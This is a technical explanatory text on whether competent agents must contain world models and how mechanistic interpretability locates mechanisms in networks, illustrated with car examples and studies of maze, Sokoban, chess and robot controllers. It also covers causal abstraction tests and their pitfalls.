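Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions do not change over time. They define a world model as an estimate of each transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

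The policy takes a goal as one of its inputs. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can offer a choice of sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

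Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy determines every transition probability P to within this error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

An analyst can calculate the estimate P̂ from the policy. If P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in P̂ is at most about 0.06. Goals a hundred times as long reduce this bound to about 0.006. Long goals can also compensate for poor performance. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy on goals of depth 1,001, its policy still determines P to within 0.06.

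### A two-state example

Suppose a car has two states, moving and stopped, and two actions, brake and accelerate. The road is icy, so braking while moving stops the car with probability 0.8. The analyst does not know this number and can see only which action the policy chooses for a given goal. The analyst offers the policy a choice between two goals:

- Brake now. Then, in ten later attempts to stop the car by braking, succeed at most k times.
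- Accelerate now. Then, in ten later attempts to stop the car by braking, succeed more than k times.

The car accelerates between attempts to get moving again. The first action is only a signal and does not count as an attempt. Once the agent has given it, the number of successes depends on chance, so a perfect agent chooses whichever goal is more likely to be achieved.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
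|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.879 | Accelerate |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.678 | Accelerate |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.376 | Brake |
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.107 | Brake |

The policy switches at k = 8. The estimate is the switching point minus one half, divided by the number of attempts, or (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75. With 100 attempts, the policy switches at k = 80 and the estimate is 0.795. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely goal if it is at least half as likely as the other. In the table, the agent could do so only at k = 8, so it might not switch until k = 9, and the estimate would then be 0.85.

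The analyst repeats this for the other three state-action pairs to complete the world model. The car never has to carry out these goals, because the analyst needs only the first action it chooses for each. The procedure does not use weights or activations, so it also works on a system whose internals the analyst cannot inspect.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of up to 100 attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. Allowing 600 attempts hardly reduced the error. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models.

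The experiment is evidence that the procedure works, but not that ordinary networks contain world models. Its agents explicitly estimated transition probabilities from their training data and planned with them, so the experimenters already knew there was a model to find.

### Determining a model and representing one

The theorem shows that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the policy, but not that any part of the network represents them. Suppose an engineer who knows about the 0.8 works out the best first action for every k and stores the answers in a table. The procedure would recover roughly 0.8 from this table, even though the table doesn't contain that number or predict what the car will do.

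Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that the network's activations must also encode the model, because the policy is a function of them. This is true only in the sense that the activations, like the policy, contain enough information to work out the probabilities. Other researchers have found signs of planning in some game-playing networks, but they had to look inside the networks to find them.

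Explaining a mistake also requires the agent's own model, which may differ from the real environment. The theorem concerns the real environment because it assumes that the agent performs well there. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. If the car braked too late because it overestimated its braking power, the procedure could then reveal the overestimate. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot prove that the agent has one.

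Some later work treats the 2025 theorem as more conclusive than it is. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, then trains a separate model to predict how the environments of language-model agents will respond. The theorem does not make such a model redundant, because an agent that encodes transition probabilities in its choices may be unable to use them to simulate anything. The term "world model" is also used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

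### When the theorems do not apply

Short-sighted agents need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action must achieve, even a perfect policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

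Many real controllers also lack the competence that the theorems require, including the robot models that did well on standard tasks but failed altered versions of them. The theorems do not apply to these robots, but the robots may still have a causal model, because an agent can have a good model and plan badly with it.

The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which a car with a camera does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses robust decisions under uncertainty. Both results still apply only to competent agents.

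### What to expect in narrow and general controllers

An investigator should not assume that a narrow controller, such as one that only keeps a car in its lane, contains a world model. The controller accepts no alternative goals, so the querying procedure cannot be used on it. Its good performance may come from a few fixed responses, like the rule of braking for obstacles. It may still have learned a model, but the investigator would need evidence from inside the network to say so.

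A controller that reaches many multi-step goals is a better candidate for containing a causal model. If tests show a low failure rate on long goals, its policy must encode a good deal about what its actions do, though it may omit rare events. If braking fails once in 1,000 attempts, for example, the permitted error with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the true probability, so the recovered model could give a failure probability of zero.

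Success at many goals also guarantees less causal knowledge than success in many altered environments does. Suppose pressing the brake turns on a dashboard lamp and a rear light at the same moment. An agent can learn from transition probabilities that both light up after braking, but not whether the current for one runs through the other. It can reach all its goals without that information unless the environment changes, for example because someone removes a bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

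These results count against Rörbeck's claim as a general statement about neural networks, because they apply to any sufficiently competent agent, whatever its design. They do not show that today's networks are that competent. They also cover only an agent's knowledge of its surroundings. To explain its own action, a controller would need to encode which of its inputs caused that action. It could encode exactly what braking does to a car on ice and still encode nothing about which inputs made it brake.

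## Finding the mechanism inside the network

To find out what a controller encodes, and whether that information affects its actions, researchers record and alter the network's activations. They call this work mechanistic interpretability, and it usually goes through five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as braking on an empty road.
2. Guess a variable that the network may compute on the way to it, such as whether the dashboard lamp is lit.
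3. Look for that variable in the activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read it.
4. Change the activations that seem to hold it.
5. Observe whether the action changes as the guess predicts.

### Reading a variable from the activations

A linear probe gives each possible value k of the variable a score:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations at one place in the network, and w_k is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The value with the highest score is the probe's reading. To train a probe, a researcher runs the controller on many inputs, records the true value each time, and adjusts the w_k, but not the controller's own weights, until the readings are as accurate as possible.

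A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a braking network computes

h₁ = max(0, S)
h₂ = max(0, L)
brake = h₁ + 0 · h₂

where S is the obstacle sensor and L the lamp. A probe on these two units reads the lamp without error, yet the lamp has no effect on the brake. Sawant and Krejčí name this as the main question that probing leaves open.

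A probe can also succeed because of a correlation. If a unit encodes only the state of the lamp, a probe trained to detect obstacles from that unit will still be right in 98% of the recorded frames. A probe with many weights may also compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random weights.

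Conversely, a network may use information that no probe can isolate. In the version of the obstacle-or-lamp network with units max(0, S + L) and max(0, S + L − 1), an obstacle alone and a lit lamp alone both produce the activations 1 and 0. No probe on these units can distinguish the two situations, even though the lamp makes the car brake.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching uses two inputs, a clean one, x, and a corrupted one, x′, which differs in a relevant detail. The researcher repeats the clean run but replaces the activations of one component c with those from the corrupted run:

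h_c(x) ← h_c(x′)

The later layers then compute the output from the replaced values. If p is the probability of the original action, researchers often measure the effect as a fall in its log-odds:

effect = ln[p_clean / (1 − p_clean)] − ln[p_patched / (1 − p_patched)]

An effect of 1.88, for example, lowers a probability of 50% to 13%.

For the car that braked on an empty road in frame 90, x′ could be the same frame with the lamp covered. In the network with h₁ = max(0, S) and h₂ = max(0, L − S), patching h₁ changes nothing, because h₁ is 0 in both runs. Patching h₂ replaces 1 with 0 and releases the brake. Ablation, a cruder method, sets activations to zero and uses no second input.

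A steering vector pushes the activations in a chosen direction:

g′ = g + αv

α sets how much of the vector v is added. v can be a probe's w_k, or the difference between the activations in two runs, one with a feature and one without it. If v represents "the lamp is lit", adding it when the road is empty should make the car brake.

All these methods require choosing which part of the network to examine, and single units are often a poor choice. Networks can represent more features in a layer than it has units, which researchers call superposition, and one unit then responds to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these features. It learns to reproduce a layer's activations after passing them through a much wider layer, where a penalty keeps all but a few units inactive. Each unit in the wide layer contributes one fixed direction, so the autoencoder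 expresses the activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. The name is a hypothesis that, like a probe's result, must be tested with an intervention.

### A maze network with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the variable was the location of a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small calculation at every position in an image. It takes a picture of a maze and outputs a step in one of four directions or no move. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it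 and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behavior, without looking inside the network, in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of them, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, improved the prediction even when the number of steps was known, although an agent looking for the shortest route would not need it.

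They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. They looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with positive activations where the cheese was.

Researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information. The contrast was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% with activations from a maze with the cheese placed at random, and by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen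 at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

Next they set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the position of a square they had chosen. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to it:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 with one channel changed and 0.695 with all 11 changed. These are averages per step, not the share of runs that reach the target square. A policy that took each step along the route with probability 0.647 would walk ten steps without a detour only about 1% of the time. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other mechanisms that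 respond to cheese.

Each steering vector worked either when added or when subtracted, but not both. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, while subtracting it did nothing. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular place, not a general attraction to cheese.

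### Plans in a Sokoban network

The cheese appears in the maze network's input image. A plan is harder to find because it concerns actions the agent has not yet taken. In the puzzle Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 channels on the same eight-by-eight grid as the board, and runs all three layers three times before each action. Its developers gave it no model of the game and no planning program.

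The researchers guessed that the network stores two variables for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also have the value "never". The true values depend on the rest of the episode, so if a probe can read them from the network's activations, those activations contain a prediction of what the agent will do. The probe for each variable used the 32 activations at one square and had 160 weights, too few for it to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than a probe that received the raw board.

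The readings, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its stored plan came to match its later actions more closely, so the extra computation improved the plan. They also saw the network replace blocked routes with longer ones. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans consists of such examples and is weaker than their evidence that it forms plans.

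Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

| Route and vectors | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
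|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors also diverted the agent in many levels, though their success varied greatly from one set to the next. Some of the effect may therefore come from simply disturbing the network. The probe's vectors still did much better than random ones in every layer.

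In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of another network with the same design, without needing probes. In 30 channels, a high activation on a square meant a box or the agent would later move from there in one specific direction. Another 29 combined several directions, eight encoded the next action, and eight showed where targets, boxes or the agent were. They could not label the remaining 21.

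The first 59 are called path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 82.5% with probes for the same variable. For the agent's own movement, it worked in 53.2% of cases with channels and 20.7% with probes. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked about 99% of the time. They attribute the probes' lower scores to the training method, which also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 20.7% is far below the 90% or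 more that Bush and colleagues achieved, but Bush and colleagues scored whole routes in specially built levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues scored single actions in ordinary play.

With the channels labelled, Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of the planning method from the weights between them:

1. Weights that respond to the picture start short path segments beside boxes, targets and the agent.
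2. Other weights extend each segment by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These spread back along a segment and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The third step explains how routes get dropped, which Bush and colleagues had only observed. The second step amounts to part of a world model, because the weights encode how each move changes position. This is direct evidence against the view that networks trained in this way learn only associations.

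The researchers could test the predictions of an account at this level. Cutting the connections used in step 4 left two competing paths active together. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 enabled the network, which was trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 board. The account also shows that the agent usually takes the shorter path because its two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take a longer path. An observer might explain the preference for shorter paths by purpose, as a way to save reward, since the agent loses 0.1 for each step. But the activations along a path do not record its length.

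### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of forecast in a much larger controller, the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine combines this network with a program that tries out sequences of moves. The researchers removed the program and studied the network alone, which assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

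The researchers wanted to know whether the chess network Leela works out later moves or relies only on how the current position looks. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. They also made a corrupted version of each puzzle with a small change, such as an extra piece. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the change would matter mainly to a network that looks ahead.

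They then patched one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Among the 61 squares that were neither the changed square nor the landing square of the first or third move, the most influential lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also traced how this information reaches the first move. Attention heads copy information between positions in a transformer. One head in the twelfth layer often copies this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the number that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had much less effect. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks.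 When Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that left the third move's square through the heads for the relevant piece, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

Finally, a probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Patching, blocking and probing all gave evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. But the puzzles are an unusual sample. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depended heavily on the position.

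The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations straight into the output stage to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, patching and probing gave the same signs of look-ahead as in solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

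Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, because 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. They built a steering vector that made the network attach less importance to reducing the opponent's threats. With the vector added near its end, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. In an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more with the vector but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The search used to produce training targets put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move in the failed puzzles, so the training objective did not cause the failures. An engineer who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in every failed puzzle.

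### Steering robot models

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied steering to two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA with 7 billion parameters and π0-FAST with 3 billion. They worked on the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each unit i has an activation fᵢ(x) and a fixed list of numbers wᵢ, which it multiplies by the activation and adds to the output. The network's output stage turns lists of the same form into words, so each wᵢ can be converted into a ranking of words. For one unit in π0-FAST, "slow", "slowest" and "calm" rank high. Models like π0-FAST are first trained as language models and later trained to output movements, but many units still had recognisable word meanings after the later training.

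To steer a model, Häon and colleagues chose a group of units with related words and held their activations at a fixed value α. They tested this in simulation with OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, running each task ten times per setting. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. The difference depended on the number of units and on α, and ranged from almost nothing to 148.54%. The effect also depended on which layers the units came from. Units for "up" shifted the gripper by 0.098 on average when chosen from all layers, 0.086 from the later half, and 0.007 from the earlier half.

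The tests on a real robot arm used π0-FAST and two tasks, putting a toy penguin in a basket and a toy seal on a plate. The researchers first trained the model on demonstrations at different heights and speeds, without labels for either. In ten runs per setting, steering the "low" units gave the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" units gave the smallest movements. Steering the "high" and "fast" units made little difference, perhaps because the model already moved high and fast. Steering randomly chosen units also had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

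In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done at each step. The test therefore shows that steering changed the model's next action, but not how a whole slow run would have gone. A group of units may also mix meanings that a robot's user would want to tell apart. Häon and colleagues give the example of "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

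### How much of each controller the studies account for

| Controller | Size | What researchers identified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3.5 million parameters | 11 channels that track the cheese | Other mechanisms that respond to cheese, and how the network settles between cheese and corner |
| Sokoban | 96 channels in three layers | Where the plan is stored and the main steps that build it | 21 channels without a label |
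| Chess | 109 million parameters | A route by which the third move affects the first | The full look-ahead algorithm, and how later layers override it |
| Robot models | 3 billion and 7 billion parameters | Groups of units that affect speed and height | How the models choose an object, a grasp or a path |

These results have no common scale, but the Sokoban account is clearly the fullest by far. It is the only one that derives the main steps of a behaviour from the weights, which are the same for every input, whereas a patching result is shown only for the inputs tested. Taufeeque and colleagues still call their work a partial reverse-engineering. The robot results explain the least, because they show how to make an arm move lower but wouldn't help an investigator find out why it reached for the wrong cup.

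Size is only part of the reason. In the maze and Sokoban networks, each channel is a map of the board, and the chess network has a list of activations for each square, so researchers knew where to look for information about a given place. Sokoban also has few rules, and people already knew what a plan for it should contain. Researchers studying a robot in a kitchen have neither of these advantages.

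### Limits in practice

Researchers chose the variables in all these studies. Mini and colleagues picked the cheese channels by eye, Bush and colleagues decided in advance what a plan would consist of, and Häon and colleagues searched for units by keyword. As with tests from outside, a variable that nobody suspects goes unexamined. Sparse autoencoders could help, because they find directions without researchers specifying what to look for. But Häon and colleagues decided against using them for robots because sparse autoencoders need a lot of data and their results depend on the data used. Open robot datasets are small and unlikely to cover everything a model has learned.

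An intervention also needs the right strength and layer, and researchers find both by trial. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 after trying values in one maze. Interventions to steer a Sokoban box worked in 56% of levels when made at one layer and 81% when made at another. A single failed attempt is poor evidence that a variable has no effect, and a success at one setting may not carry over to others. Explanations built from such interventions also need separate checks.

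The work is also slow. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect all 96 channels of their network by hand, but OpenVLA has about 352,000 units of the kind that Häon and colleagues grouped. At a minute each, inspecting them all would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. Programs can do some of this. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote one that labels channels by how well they predict later moves, and it found the same kinds of channel in four more networks. But they first had to inspect channels by hand to learn which kinds to look for.

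Explaining a single incident takes less work. If outside tests have already shown that covering the lamp releases the brake, a program can patch each unit in turn between the two versions of the frame and list the units that carried the lamp's influence on the brake in frame 90. To find out what those units do in other frames, and whether deleting them is safe, an engineer has to run further experiments for each behaviour they might affect.

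## Checking whether an account of the mechanism is right

An engineer who has patched and steered a network ends up with an account of how it works, such as "this unit detects the lamp, and its output applies the brake". The account is a small causal model, so the engineer can check it by making the same change in the account and in the network and comparing the results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that this comparison gives mechanistic interpretability a theoretical foundation.

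An account is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the account's variables has the same effect on the output as intervening on the matching activations. A map specifies which activations match each variable, and which of their values match each value of the variable. Kekić and colleagues used the same kind of consistency condition to summarise whole episodes of behaviour.

### The interchange test

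Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, A and B, and should slow down if exactly one of them is on, because the sensors then disagree. A network with two units can compute this:

g₁ = max(0, A + B)
g₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)
output = g₁ − 2g₂

The car slows down if the output is above ½. With both sensors off, both units and the output are 0. With one sensor on, the units are 1 and 0 and the output is 1. With both on, the units are 2 and 1 and the output is 0.

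One account of this network has two variables. P is 1 if at least one sensor is on, Q is 1 if both are on, and the car slows down if P is 1 and Q is 0. The map reads P = 1 from any g₁ of 1 or more, and Q = 1 from g₂ = 1. An analyst can test Q as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as both sensors on, and a source input, such as only A on.
2. Run the account and the network on the source input, and record Q = 0 and g₂ = 0.
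3. Run both on the base input, but put in the recorded values of Q and g₂.
4. Compare the outputs. The account has P = 1 and Q = 0, so it predicts that the car slows down. The network has g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 0, so its output is 2 and the car does slow down.
5. Repeat this for every pair of inputs.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

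accuracy(Q) = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s [account's output = network's output]

N is the number of possible inputs, b is the base and s is the source. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. Four inputs make 16 pairs, and this account matches the network on all of them, for both P and Q.

In a second account with the same P and Q, the car slows down if P and Q differ. This account is right for every ordinary input, because Q is never 1 when P is 0. But if the base has both sensors off and the source has both on, replacing the base's Q with the source's gives P = 0 and Q = 1. The second account predicts that the car slows down, but the network's output is 0 − 2 = −2 and the car carries on. The second account therefore scores 15/16, or 0.94, for each variable.

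Even an account that predicted no effect from any swap would score 11/16, or 0.69, because only 5 of the 16 swaps of either unit change what the car does.

### How many accounts can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the same function so that they could enumerate the candidate accounts. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. They searched this network for accounts in two ways.

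In one search, the researchers started from the network. They isolated every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the units and connections, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations, such as "both inputs on". Each circuit had 536 consistent labellings on average, which makes about 45,500 accounts in total. In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for placements in the network where either one passed the interchange test with an accuracy of 1. They found 159 such placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

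Some of these accounts differ very little. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for the function, and four of them passed, in 12 placements. Two of the four amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which mean the same thing, and their placements use the same units. But for each formula, two different units in the first hidden layer passed as the one that checks for "at least one", so the test doesn't settle where the network makes that check.

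The search that started from circuits found 114,230 accounts of this second network. The two searches covered different candidates, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a circuit that works alone, with labels that fit, is easier to find than an account that predicts the result of every swap.

The median number of accounts rose as the networks grew from two to five units per layer, from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several functions (up to four) at once. A controller also uses the same units for many purposes, which might reduce the ambiguity, but these experiments did not include a controller. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 perfect circuits in the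 last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues list papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, but their results suggest that more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. If an account has passed the test, an engineer can rely on its predictions for the swaps in the test, even if other accounts passed too. But the engineer can't conclude that the units outside the account play no part. Choosing the simplest account doesn't show which one is right either, since a quite different account may need only one more unit. A stricter standard would require an account to cover all of the network's states, with a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

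### When the map does the work

In the car example, the map reads each variable from a single unit. Larger networks may spread a variable over many units, so researchers first transform a layer's activations g into a new list of numbers, swap some entries of that list, and transform it back:

g′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(g)))

The alignment map φ can be any invertible function. Researchers usually train it to maximize interchange accuracy. If φ is a rotation, each entry of its output corresponds to a direction in the activations, like the directions that linear probes use.

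With no restriction on φ, the test becomes empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some φ will then match any account of a task to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text or for images with a fixed set of pixel values.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one setting of the activations that produces it.
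- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the account's variables its own share.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, the activations identify the input, so φ can work out what the account predicts for that input. The inverse of φ can then replace the activations with ones that make the network output this prediction, so the account's calculation happens in φ rather than in the network.

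The two-unit network above does not meet the second assumption, because A alone and B alone give the same activations. So no map could match it to an account that depends on which sensor is on. Large networks lose less information. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

They also trained such maps, using a reversible neural network as φ. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The account had a single inner variable for the order of the names. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In another experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. With rotations, the match was clearly worse in the third layer than in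 the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network makes the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the comparisons happen.

Testing on new cases exposes some of these matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. But maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the test cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that a memorised match cannot handle.

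Restricting φ to rotations avoids the problem and gave more sensible results. As the largest language model learned the task, the accuracy with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas the accuracy with the most complex map was almost perfect from the start. The restriction assumes that the network stores the variables as directions, and there is evidence that some networks store some variables in other ways. If no rotation matches, the account may be wrong, or the network may hold the right variable in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. The Sokoban studies also made assumptions about how the network stores variables, as Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the plan in single channels and Bush and colleagues looked for it in directions.

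### Activations the network never has

The swap that distinguished the two accounts of the car set g₁ to 0 and g₂ to 1. No input produces these activations, because they would require both sensors to be on and off at the same time. The accounts therefore differ only in what they predict for a state that the network never enters in use. Both explain the car's actual behavior equally well, but an engineer who plans to edit g₂ needs the first account.

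Interventions often push a network's activations outside their natural distribution. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations of two units, plotted against each other, fill a disc. Combining one point's horizontal coordinate with another's vertical coordinate can give a point √2 times as far from the centre as the disc's edge. Repeated swaps will eventually leave any region that isn't a box aligned with the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping activations through a trained linear map. All three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution.

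The shift is harmless if it doesn't change the output of the later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations g by a matrix W, adding a shift v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(g + v) = Wg. The same is true if the next step uses only the sign of a number and the shift doesn't change that sign. But a shift that leaves Wg unchanged can still change the individual terms that add up to it, which matters if the claim is about those terms.

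A harmful shift makes the network respond through a part that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct an example with two classes, which can stand for "brake" and "don't brake". Four activations a, b, c and d feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The car brakes if the outputs of the three units add up to more than 0. In normal use, the activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) when it brakes, and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) when it does not. The third unit outputs 0 in all four cases. An analyst builds a steering vector by subtracting the average of the second pair from the average of the first, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The outputs of the first two units stay at 0, the third rises to 0.5, and the car brakes. The vector worked through a unit that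 plays no part in normal braking, so its success does not show that it captures what normally makes the network brake.

In an extended version of the example, such a patch can look safe in one context but produce a third, unrelated output in another, and nobody can test every context.

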